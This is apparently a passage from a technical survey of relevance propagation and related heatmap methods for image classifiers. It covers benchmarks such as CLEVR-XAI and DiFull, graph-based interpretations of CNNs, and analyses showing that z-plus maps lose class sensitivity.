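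Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject deletion tests. They accept a completely black image as the reference input, but point out that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for it, so the baseline for its other outputs is those values rather than zero. They propose measuring the error between what an explanation accounts for and the output it should explain. If that error is calculated only from totals, it can't distinguish LRP-0 from z-plus in the worked graph, since both account for the full 5.

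Another response is to train a new network on the damaged images, so that it is tested on the same kind of image it learned from. Arras and colleagues describe one such test, Remove and Retrain, which replaces the top-ranked pixels of every image with an average colour before retraining. The ranking is good if accuracy falls further than it does when random pixels are replaced. In the paper that introduced the test, gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backprop (a gradient method that discards negative signals at each ReLU) did no better than a random ranking.

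However, the heatmaps explained the original network, not the retrained one. If the original network recognised birds only by their beaks and the heatmaps correctly marked the beaks, the retrained network could learn to use the feathers instead and lose hardly any accuracy. The heatmaps would then look useless even though they were faithful.

### Synthetic images with a known answer

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI, a dataset in which the relevant region is known, so heatmaps can be tested without damaging the images. It contains 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten coloured shapes on a plain grey surface, and 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each answer depends on one object, so a good heatmap should put its relevance there. The network that answers the questions has four convolutional layers for the image and a separate part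 for the question, and it gets 98.2% of the simple questions right.

The researchers measured mass accuracy, which is the relevance inside the object's outline divided by the total relevance, and rank accuracy. For rank accuracy, they took as many of the highest-relevance pixels as the outline contains and calculated the fraction that fell inside it. The table gives averages over correctly answered simple questions. Grad-CAM, in the last row, weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and adds them to produce a coarse map.

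| Method | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z-plus with z-box in the first layer | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backprop, z-plus in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
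| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

LRP and Integrated Gradients avoided the empty background about equally well, but LRP was better at picking out the object in the question. On harder questions involving several objects, LRP's mass accuracy was 0.82 with the strictest choice of relevant objects. It rose to 0.90 on simple questions that the network answered with near-certainty, so some of the relevance outside the target object may come from the network's uncertainty.

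These figures show each method at its best, because Arras and colleagues tuned each method's settings on this same benchmark. The settings mattered a great deal. Integrated Gradients, which compares the image with a reference image, had an accuracy of only 0.27 when the reference was black. The epsilon rule, which had narrowly led the deletion tests, performed very poorly when applied to every layer. The two studies used different networks, tasks and measures, so neither result refutes the other, but together they give no reason to prefer one rule everywhere.

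The benchmark also assumes that the network uses only the object itself. For questions about shape, it might use the object's shadow, which lies outside the outline. Questions about colour avoid this problem, and LRP's mass accuracy on them was 0.87, close to its overall figure. The outline also covers the whole object, which is a more serious limit for tracing parts. A heatmap that coloured the sphere evenly would get a perfect mass accuracy no matter which part of the sphere the network used. The measures also require non-negative heatmaps, so they don't test whether negative relevance is correct.

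### Localisation at several depths

Rao and colleagues returned to photographs and tested methods at different layers. They arranged four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a 2×2 grid, each of which the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They explained the score of one class and measured what fraction of the positive relevance fell on the matching photograph. A perfect result is 1, and spreading relevance evenly gives 0.25.

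Rao and colleagues computed maps for VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, at the input, the ninth convolution and the sixteenth and last convolution. A map at a hidden layer explains only the part of the network above it, so methods that usually stop at the last convolution, such as Grad-CAM, have a much easier task than those that go down to the pixels. Much of the difference between methods disappeared when they were compared at the same layer. Gradient times input was about as good as Grad-CAM at the last convolution, but at the input its relevance was nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it.

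LRP did well at all three depths with the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, z-plus in the convolutions and z-box in the first layer. This performance depended on favouring positive contributions. When Rao and colleagues replaced z-plus with the gamma rule, localisation was poor for values of γ up to 0.01, especially at the input, but good for larger values.

They explain that if the convolutional layers pass on only positive contributions, relevance keeps the sign it had at the last convolution all the way to the input. The input map then localises well largely because the map at the last convolution already did, and negative contributions in between have no effect on it. A high score at the input is therefore weak evidence that the rule followed the intermediate layers correctly.

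The grid has another weakness. The network processes all four photographs together, so if two of them show different breeds of dog, relevance on the wrong dog may be faithful. Rao and colleagues built a stricter version, DiFull, in which each photograph passes through the convolutions separately and only one can affect the score. They also put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner. Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could have affected the score. LRP and the gradient methods were almost perfect, including gradient times input, whose maps had been noisy on the ordinary grid. Rao and colleagues point out that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, since it doesn't measure whether the relevance inside the right photograph is correct.

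LRP's success on DiFull does not extend to every network either. Two networks can compute the same function with different internal connections, and z-plus may assign different relevance to their inputs. Suppose the worked graph gets a third input, a3 = 5, and two more hidden neurons that each copy it. The output adds one copy and subtracts the other, so a3 has no effect on it. Z-plus leaves out the subtracted copy, and the added copy supplies 5 of the 10 units of positive contribution to the output, so a3 receives 2.5, half of the total relevance. LRP-0 gives it 5 − 5 = 0. Rao and colleagues also showed that pixels with no influence on the output can receive high relevance.

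### Certified pixels

Heatmaps can also change a lot when the image changes imperceptibly, even if the prediction stays the same. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a way to guarantee parts of a map against such changes. They make 100 copies of an image with random noise, compute a heatmap for each, and mark the top K% of pixels as important. A pixel is certified if the copies agree on its label often enough to establish, with 99.9% confidence, that more than 75% of all possible noisy copies would agree. Its label in the combined map is then safe against any change to the image smaller than

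radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

where σ is the strength of the noise, τ is the required agreement of 75%, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The radius is a distance over the whole image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224×224 photograph, it allows a change of only about 0.00026 in each. The guarantee also covers the combined map, not the heatmap of the original photograph.

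Anani and colleagues applied this to twelve methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images. They ran LRP on the four convolutional networks, with the same z-plus settings that Rao and colleagues had favoured. At the input, LRP had the second-highest share of certified pixels, behind RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting class scores. The other methods based on a backward pass had almost no certified pixels. Some of them still got higher localisation scores than LRP on image grids, but these scores covered only their few certified pixels.

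At the last convolutional layer, every method became more stable, and most localised well. Plain gradients and guided backprop had the most certified pixels in the convolutional networks but localised no better than chance. They produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image, which made their heatmaps robust but useless as explanations.

The study also supports the objection to deletion tests. At the input, removing the certified pixels of LRP and RISE caused the steepest falls in the network's confidence. At the last layer, removing the certified pixels of plain gradients and guided backprop also caused steep falls, even though these maps had not found the right region. Anani and colleagues attribute this to the grid patterns, because deleting them disrupts the network.

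Anani and colleagues conclude that LRP and RISE offer the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness. However, RISE performed poorly at every layer in earlier tests by Rao and colleagues. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 random masks and Anani and colleagues used 6,000, which may explain part of the difference. LRP has performed more consistently across studies, but mostly with composites that use the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers.

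### What pixel tests leave open about hidden units

A heatmap can be correct even when the relevance of hidden units is wrong. Suppose the worked graph had an exact copy of h1 with no connection to the output. A faulty trace might give the copy the relevance of 3 that belongs to h1. Because the copy has the same incoming weights, it would pass the same amounts to a1 and a2, so the heatmap and the result of every test on it would be unchanged. The tests by Rao and colleagues at hidden layers would also miss the mistake, because they measure where in the image relevance lies, not which channel holds it.

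An error can also arise below the layer of interest. LRP-0 and z-plus assign different relevances to the inputs of the worked graph, but both start from the same hidden relevances, 3 for h1 and 2 for h2. Setting h1 to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting h2 to zero lowers it by 2, so both rules give correct relevances for the hidden layer.

Checking a hidden trace therefore requires changing the hidden units. In the example with the copy, setting h1 to zero lowers the output by 3, while setting the copy to zero leaves it unchanged, which shows the error. Researchers later ran this kind of ablation on channels that respond to watermarks. Others randomised the weights of upper layers to see whether the relevance below them changed.

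## 2017 to 2020: graphs of object parts built without relevance

While most users of relevance propagation kept only the pixel heatmap, other researchers drew graphs of a network's hidden units from its activations or its weights. They didn't pass a class score backward, so the edges in their graphs don't represent shares of relevance.

### Separating the parts in one filter

*Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem that one filter may respond to both the head and the neck of a horse. The filter's channel then has several peaks on a single photograph, some of which may come from the background. A graph with one node per channel merges these peaks, so the explanatory graph gives each filter several nodes, each meant to represent one part.

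Zhang and colleagues distinguished parts from noise by assuming that a real part has other parts near it in a consistent arrangement. If an activation peak marks a horse's ear, filters in the layer above should respond to the face around it, at roughly the same offset in every photograph. A noise peak, such as one on a fence post, has no consistent response near it.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to tell one animal category from background, using photographs cropped to the animal. The graph covers four of the network's convolutions: features.19, features.21, features.26 and features.28. They fixed the number of nodes in advance at 40 per filter in the lower two layers and 20 in the upper two, or 61,440 in all, so the graph can't show how many parts a filter mixes.

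Each node V has a usual position μ_V in the image and links to 15 nodes in the graph layer above. Once the method has found a linked node V' at position p_V', that node predicts where V should be:

predicted position of V = p_V' + (μ_V − μ_V')

The edge stores the offset in brackets, with a bell curve around the predicted position to allow for variation. The 15 bell curves combine into one. If they are equally wide, its centre is V's usual position plus the average shift of the 15 upper nodes. For example, suppose an ear node has just two upper nodes, which appear 10 and 14 pixels to the right of their usual places. If the ear is usually 60 pixels from the left edge, the prediction is 72. The method then scores every position in the filter's channel and places the node at the highest score:

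score = activation × probability of that position given the upper nodes

If the channel has peaks at 70 and 130 pixels, the node goes to the one at 70 unless the other is much stronger.

Fitting the graph requires no part labels. The method treats the activation at each position as a number of votes for that position, and looks for nodes that make the votes likely:

likelihood = Π over positions x of [Σ over nodes V of P(V) × P(x | V, upper nodes)]^(votes at x)

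The sum includes an extra node that accepts votes anywhere with the same probability, which absorbs noise. Fitting runs from the top layer down, with four steps in each layer:

1. Give every node a random usual position.
2. Work out how likely each vote is to belong to each of the filter's nodes.
3. Shift the usual positions to make the votes more likely.
4. Choose for each node the 15 upper nodes that best predict its position.

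Steps 2 to 4 repeat 20 times. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a mixture model when nobody knows which component produced each observation. Nodes in the top layer have no nodes above them, so the method relies only on their usual position in the cropped photograph.

Zhang and colleagues describe an edge as encoding both co-activation and a stable spatial relation, but the formula for an edge depends mostly on the spatial relation. The upper node contributes only its position, not the strength of its response. The formula also leaves out the network's weights, and the graph skips features.24. An edge therefore shows that two patterns tend to appear in a fixed arrangement, but not that the network computed one from the other.

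### Part consistency and part localisation

Human raters looked at the highest-scoring detections of each node and counted how many showed the same part. The nodes were purer than raw filters by this measure. A second test replaced the raters with labelled landmarks on bird photographs from the CUB200-2011 dataset. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each detection to the bird's head, back and tail as a fraction of the image diagonal, and averaged the three standard deviations:

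location instability = (SD of distance to head + SD of distance to back + SD of distance to tail) / 3

A detector that stays on one part should have a low value. The table compares the 500 top-scoring nodes with the 500 most active filters, using the 20 best images for each. The residual networks have connections that skip layers, and the VAE-GAN generates images.

| Detector | VGG-16 | 50-layer residual network | 152-layer residual network | VAE-GAN encoder |
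|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw filter | 0.1398 | 0.1328 | 0.1346 | 0.1944 |
| Explanatory graph node | 0.0638 | 0.0848 | 0.0858 | 0.1066 |

Instability fell by 54% in VGG-16 and by 36% in the two residual networks. Some of this drop is expected because the method is designed to favor peaks in predictable positions, while a raw filter's strongest peak can jump from one part to another. A detector that always chose the same spot in the crop might also do fairly well on birds in similar poses, but the comparison didn't include one.

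Zhang and colleagues then used the nodes to find a named part, the animal's head, from only three labelled examples per category. For each example, they selected nodes that fitted the labelled head and stored their offsets from it. On a new photograph, the selected nodes jointly predict the head's position, and the method uses the prediction from the example with the highest total score. This structure is called an And-Or graph because it combines nodes within an example (And) and then chooses between examples (Or). The next table gives the normalised distance between the predicted and true positions, averaged over categories, so lower is better.

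| Dataset | Explanatory graph | And-Or graph with patterns chosen using part labels | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200-2011 (birds) | 0.0862 | 0.0915 | 0.2333 |
| Pascal VOC Part (6 animals) | 0.1765 | 0.1767 | 0.244 |
| ILSVRC Animal-Part (30 animals) | 0.1250 | 0.1344 | 0.184 |

An earlier And-Or graph (middle column), which used part labels to pick its patterns, was nearly as accurate as the explanatory graph, so much of the lead over other methods probably comes from the And-Or graph. The explanatory graph's own achievement was to match that accuracy with patterns mined without part labels.

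*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, a longer version of the paper, adds a stricter measure that counts a head as found only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half of their combined area. The explanatory graph found 20.3% of heads on Pascal VOC Part and 39.1% on ILSVRC Animal-Part, compared with 15.5% and 31.9% for Fast R-CNN, an object detector. On Pascal VOC Part, other methods beat the graph on cows, horses and sheep. The graph estimates a part's centre but not its size, which puts it at a disadvantage on this measure.

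All of these tests measure whether a node finds a part, which it can do even if the classifier ignores that part. One further experiment came close to testing whether the classifier uses the parts. Zhang and colleagues set all activations to zero except those assigned to the top 10% of nodes, then passed the result to a separate network that reconstructs images. The reconstructions kept the animal's appearance but lost background detail. Passing the same activations to the rest of the classifier would have shown whether those parts were enough to produce the class score.

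### Reading a car detector from the weights

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier whose main layers, named mixed3a to mixed5b, each run several convolutions in parallel. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. A feature is often a single channel but can be a combination of channels.

A simple example is a curve detector in mixed3b, which takes input from detectors of shorter curves. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each pair of channels. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights trace the curve, so the mixed3b detector responds when short pieces of curve line up. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative.

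A car detector in mixed4c works in a similar way with larger parts. It combines detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels from the previous layer, and its weights are higher for windows at the top of the filter and wheels at the bottom. One can therefore see the layout of a car in the weights without running the network on a photograph. Images are still needed to establish that the lower channels detect wheels and windows. Olah and colleagues used photographs that strongly activate a channel and synthetic images optimised to activate it.

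In the next layer, the network spreads the car detector's information over several channels that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it saves channels, since a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. It also makes the graph harder to read, because an edge leaving one of these channels could carry evidence of a dog or of a car. Channel 55 in mixed4e is also polysemantic, responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected channels have five meanings each, the single edge between them stands for 25 possible connections.

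The explanatory graph would probably not help here. It separates parts that keep a stable arrangement within one kind of animal, and cat faces and car fronts have no stable arrangement.

Many channels in InceptionV1 connect through a narrow intermediate layer, so Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights into and out of that layer to get one grid. They note that this ignores the ReLU in between. An edge in the drawing can therefore differ from what the network does on a given image.

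An advantage of circuits is that researchers can use them to predict what will happen if someone edits the weights. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides from a 2020 talk, Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that face right. The team also wrote a small program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, and the resulting curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones. *Zoom In* doesn't report a similar edit for the car circuit, and its account of that circuit relies on reading the weights and on the names given to the channels.

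Analyzing neurons by hand is slow. By Olah's count, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) calls manual analysis impractical for large models, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still lists a large-scale picture of InceptionV1 as future work. Some of the individual findings have held up well. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found curve detectors that combine lines at different angles in three newer image models that aren't convolutional networks.

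### Summit and its class-level graphs

An explanation of one photograph may miss what a network does for a whole class. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) is an interactive tool that draws one graph for each ImageNet class in InceptionV1, using all of the class's images.

Summit selects nodes by activation. For each image, it finds the largest value in every channel, then records the most active channels until they account for 3% of the layer's total. A channel's importance for a class is the number of images of that class in which Summit recorded it.

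To build edges, Summit multiplies a lower channel's activations by the weights that lead to an upper channel, which gives the contribution at each position, and keeps the largest value. In each image, it records the five lower channels with the highest values for each upper channel. An edge's strength is the number of images in which the lower channel was among those five. Summit then runs PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages by their links, and keeps the top channels in each layer. Producing graphs for all 1,000 classes took less than 24 hours on a workstation with eight graphics processors.

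The graph for "tench", a fish, contained detectors for fingers, hands and people, but no fish detectors until the middle layer mixed4d. Hohman and colleagues checked the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding the fish. The graph for "lionfish", a venomous fish that people don't normally hold, had no people detectors and relied on stripes and quills. Hohman and colleagues concluded that the network uses people detectors to represent the tench.

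That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If most tench photographs contain hands, hand detectors will be active in most of them whether or not they raise the "tench" score. Switching those channels off, or testing photographs of a tench on its own, would settle the question. While building Summit, Hohman and colleagues found that five channels in the early layers had high activations for every class. One of them, channel 67 of mixed3a, responds to the frame of the image. The researchers decided that high activations made these channels wrongly appear important, and removed them before drawing the final graphs.

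### Four kinds of edge

The worked graph illustrates the differences. Its inputs a1 = 1 and a2 = 2 feed the hidden neurons h1 and h2, and its output is h1 + 2 × h2 = 5.

| Edge | Both ends active | Weight | Contribution | Relevance with LRP-0 | Relevance with z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 to h1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a2 to h1 | Yes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a1 to h2 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
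| a2 to h2 | Yes | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Co-activation is the same for all four edges, even though the last one lowers h2. The explanatory graph also requires parts to keep a stable position relative to each other, which rules out many coincidences. But two parts of a horse keep a stable arrangement because of the horse's anatomy, and the network may not connect them.

The weights show which edges raise a neuron's activation and which lower it, but not which edges mattered on a given image. For example, the car circuit includes the edge from the wheel neuron even when a hedge hides the car's wheels in the photograph.

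Summit builds its edges from contributions, so they depend on the image. It keeps only the largest contributions, which tends to hide edges with negative contributions, such as the one from a2 to h2. It also records five inputs for every upper channel, including channels that have no effect on the class.

Only the relevance columns depend on what happens above the hidden layer. If the output stopped using h2, the first three columns would stay the same, but the relevance of both edges into h2 would fall to zero. Each relevance column also adds up to the output of 5, so its entries are shares of the score, unlike those in the other columns. But the two rules give different values for the edges into h2, so a relevance edge, unlike a weight edge, depends on the choice of rule.

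Research on shrinking networks gives some independent evidence that information from the output matters. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) compares ways of choosing which channels to delete. Scores based on weights alone did surprisingly well, but deleting the most channels for a given accuracy required labelled images and gradients. Some newer work chooses edges by intervention. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) studies vision transformers, a different type of image network, and uses activation patching, which swaps activations between an image and a version of it without the object.

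The early graphs did some things better than relevance edges. The explanatory graph stores where an ear belongs relative to a face, and the car circuit shows windows above wheels. Later composition graphs, built from relevance, sum that relevance over positions, so their edges alone don't record this layout. The explanatory graph also separates the parts that a single filter mixes, while a relevance edge between two channels combines them. Weight edges describe the network on all images, including combinations of parts that a particular photograph doesn't contain.

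Summit's strength was its coverage of whole classes, since a few heatmaps of other fish would not reveal the hands in the tench photographs. Hohman and colleagues suggested replacing the activations in their aggregation with LRP relevance scores. This would probably have removed the channel that responds to the image frame, if the network did not use that channel.

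## 2018 to 2025: whether the backward pass loses track of the class

If a photograph contains a zebra and an elephant, the heatmap for "zebra" should differ from the heatmap for "African elephant". *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) showed that LRP doesn't always achieve this. The paper applied LRP to VGG-16 on photographs of both animals, using the z-box rule in the first layer and z-plus in all the others. The two heatmaps were almost the same, and each highlighted both animals.

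Gu and colleagues found the same result with other photographs on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each photograph, they computed one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The four maps were nearly identical.

Gu and colleagues blamed the ReLU and max-pooling steps. The image determines which neurons these steps let relevance reach, so the same neurons receive relevance whichever class the pass starts from. This can't be the whole explanation, because LRP-0 is limited to the same active neurons and its maps still change considerably from class to class. Which neurons are active doesn't determine how much relevance each one gets.

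### Subtracting the other classes

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which computes a second map for everything except the target class and subtracts it:

contrastive map = max(0, map for the target − map for the rest)

The second map starts from the same total score, divided equally among all the other classes. In another version, it starts from the target class with the signs of the last layer's weights reversed. Since z-plus conserves relevance, the two maps have the same total, and identical maps would cancel completely. The method therefore depends on the small differences that remain after subtracting what the maps share. On the zebra and elephant photographs, the contrastive maps marked only the target animal.

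The numerical gains were smaller. Gu and colleagues replaced the 9×9-pixel patch around each map's highest point with average colours and measured the drop in the output for the correct class, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On VGG-16, the average drop was 0.371 for LRP, 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions, and 0.448 for guided backprop. Guided backprop had the largest drop even though it barely distinguishes between classes, so this test can't be measuring class-sensitivity very well. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a method can do well by finding that object regardless of which class is being explained.

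Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, objected to the equal division among the other classes. With 1,000 classes, the elephant receives only 1/999 of the amount subtracted from the zebra, the same as a class that has nothing to do with the photograph. Their variant starts from the gradient of the target's softmax probability. If y_t is the probability of the target class and y_n that of another class n, the starting relevances are

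target: y_t × (1 − y_t)

every other class: −y_t × y_n

With probabilities of 0.6 for "zebra", 0.3 for "African elephant" and 0.1 for a third class, the backward pass starts with 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. These add up to zero, as in contrastive LRP, but most of the subtraction now falls on "African elephant".

Iwana and colleagues also used a better test of class-sensitivity, in which they explained the second most probable class instead of the correct one. Masking the highest point of an ordinary LRP map raised the probability of that second class, probably because the point was on the main object. Masking a random patch also raised it. Their own method lowered the probability more than any other method they tested, at every patch size from one to nine pixels. Their method did poorly when the object filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it.

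Both variants change the relevance at the output and leave the rules below it alone.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In their main test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new heatmap with the original after each step. They also randomised layers one at a time. Finally, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method whose maps stay the same throughout these tests can't be explaining the learned decision.

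The main experiments tested gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backprop, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the previous two), and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The networks were Inception v3 for ImageNet and small networks for images of digits and clothing. LRP appears only in an appendix figure showing the epsilon rule on digits. The study therefore provides no evidence about z-plus, although people often cite it against relevance methods in general.

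Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. A later group found that a bug had kept the guided backprop maps identical when the early layers were randomised, but guided backprop also failed that group's test.

After several layers had been randomised, the gradient times input maps still showed the recognisable outline of a bird, and their ranking of pixels by absolute relevance remained similar. But the ranking by signed relevance lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline survives because the method multiplies by the pixel values, which randomisation doesn't change. LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks, so the signs in its maps should also depend on the learned weights, but a viewer who looks only at the shape could miss a change in them.

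### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a mathematical reason why z-plus maps hardly depend on the class. The rule can be written as a matrix. If R_upper lists the relevances of one layer's neurons and R_lower those of the layer below, then

R_lower = Z × R_upper, where Z_ij = z⁺_ij / Σ over inputs k of z⁺_kj

Each column of Z shows how one upper neuron divides its relevance. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1. Applying the rule to the whole network multiplies these matrices together:

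pixel map = Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n × start

The start is a list with the class score in one place and zeros everywhere else. Choosing a different class changes only the start.

Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). A pass for the first class starts with (1, 0) and gives (0.6, 0.4) after one layer and (0.52, 0.48) after two. After five layers, the relevances are about (0.5002, 0.4998) for the first class and (0.4998, 0.5002) for the second, which starts with (0, 1). Each layer divides the gap between the two classes' relevances by five. The total for each class is still 1, so checking conservation does not reveal the shrinking gap.

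Sixt and colleagues proved that products of non-negative matrices behave like this in general. Under conditions given below, a longer and longer product approaches a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same column c. Multiplying such a matrix by any start gives

product × start = (a number) × c

The class then affects only that number. Heatmaps are normally rescaled before display, which removes this difference, although a negative number would still swap the map's colours.

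The proof follows the angles between the columns. Let s_n be the cosine of the largest angle between any two columns after n matrices, and let v_i be the columns, scaled to length 1. Adding another matrix replaces the columns with weighted sums of the old ones, and none of the weights are negative. For two new columns with weights a_i and b_j,

cosine = Σ a_i × b_j × (v_i · v_j) / (length of Σ a_i v_i × length of Σ b_j v_j) ≥ s_n

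This holds because every product v_i · v_j is at least s_n, and neither length can exceed the sum of its weights. The largest angle therefore cannot grow. Geometrically, the new columns must lie inside the cone spanned by the old ones.

The angle must also shrink to zero, which requires the matrices to have bounded size and converge to a limit in which no column is zero or at right angles to another. Two columns are at right angles if the corresponding upper neurons share no inputs, in which case their relevance never mixes. This happens in a max-pooling step that passes all relevance to the largest value, since its windows don't overlap.

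A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at one position but never mixes positions, so the relevances converge separately at each position. Overlapping 3×3 filters also mix positions, but more slowly than a fully connected layer does.

Negative entries can prevent the collapse. The matrix with rows (1.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1.2) also conserves relevance, but it multiplies the gap between the two classes by 1.4 at each layer. After five layers, the first class has relevances of about 3.19 and −2.19, and the second has the same values in reverse order. However, these relevances are much larger than the score they are supposed to divide.

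### Measurements on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

The theorem concerns infinite products of matrices, but VGG-16 has only sixteen layers with weights. Sixt and colleagues first simulated chains of random matrices with roughly the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating the filters as 1×1. The products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially, and after about seven matrices their columns were identical to within rounding error.

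They then measured convergence in trained networks. They replaced the relevance at the output with two lists of random numbers, passed each back through the network, and calculated the cosine similarity of the results at each layer. A similarity of 1 means the starting point no longer matters. They did this five times for each of 200 images, comparing convolutional layers position by position. The table shows the results for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a network with fifty layers and skip connections.

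| Rule | Does it converge? |
|---|---|
| z-plus, including deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backprop | Yes, and among the fastest |
| Alpha-beta with α = 2, β = 1 | Yes |
| Alpha-beta with α = 5, β = 4 | Less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| Guided backprop and deconvolution | Yes, though not because of non-negative matrices |
| LRP-0 | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |
| DeepLIFT with positive and negative relevance kept apart | Yes |

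All the rules that converged, except α = 5 on VGG-16, reached a median similarity of at least 0.99. Even in a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the median for z-plus was above 0.999999.

The heatmaps agreed with these measurements. Sixt and colleagues used z-plus on VGG-16 to explain one photograph first as "Persian cat" and then as "King Charles spaniel". They scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, and the L1 norm of the difference (the sum of its absolute values) was 0.000371. Over all the images, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. The converging rules scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. When they randomised VGG-16 from the top down, the converging rules still produced similar maps after some convolutions had random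 weights.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* introduced DeepLIFT, which explains how the output differs from the output for a reference image. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but its rule for linear layers lets them affect each other, because negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this interaction, the method converged as their theory predicted. This is good evidence that negative contributions keep the classes apart.

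The study did not include the gamma rule, but the rule approaches z-plus as γ grows, so it should converge when γ is large. Larger values of γ were also the ones that localised well on the image grids of Rao and colleagues.

The z-plus rule nevertheless had the best scores on CLEVR-XAI, where it had to pick out one object among several. Part of the reason may be that the network takes the question as an input. A different question changes the activations, and therefore the matrices, so the map can change with the question even if the backward pass barely distinguishes between answers. In an image classifier, by contrast, a photograph of a zebra and an elephant produces the same activations whichever class someone asks about.

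### Composites

The usual remedy is a composite that avoids z-plus near the output. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes one that had become common by then. It uses the epsilon rule with a small ε (or LRP-0) in the fully connected layers, alpha-beta in the convolutions, and often the flat or z-box rule in the first layer. The fully connected layers can then pass on negative relevance, while the convolutions avoid the noise of LRP-0.

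To test this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much relevance fell inside a box drawn around the object:

μ = positive relevance inside the box / all positive relevance

μ_w = μ × area of the image / area of the box

The second measure, μ_w, allows for small objects. If a box covers a quarter of the image and contains half the relevance, μ is 0.5 and μ_w is 2. Spreading relevance evenly over the image always gives a μ_w of 1. The experiments used CaffeNet, a fairly shallow network, on about 10,000 Pascal VOC photographs, many of which show objects of several classes, and VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

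| Rules | μ_w, Pascal VOC | μ, Pascal VOC | μ_w, ImageNet | μ, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule in the first layer | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Guided backprop | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| z-plus in every layer | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Relevance spread evenly | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

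Switching from z-plus in every layer to the composite with α = 1 raised μ_w by 79% on Pascal VOC but by only 6% on ImageNet. The networks also differed between the datasets, which may have affected the gains, but the result fits the idea that z-plus marks every prominent object, which does little harm when the photograph contains only one. LRP-0 scored higher than z-plus on Pascal VOC but lower on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to the greater depth of VGG-16, since gradients become noisier with depth.

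Kohlbrenner and colleagues also checked that the networks relied mainly on the object. They covered either the object or the background with average colours, and the class score consistently fell more when they covered the object.

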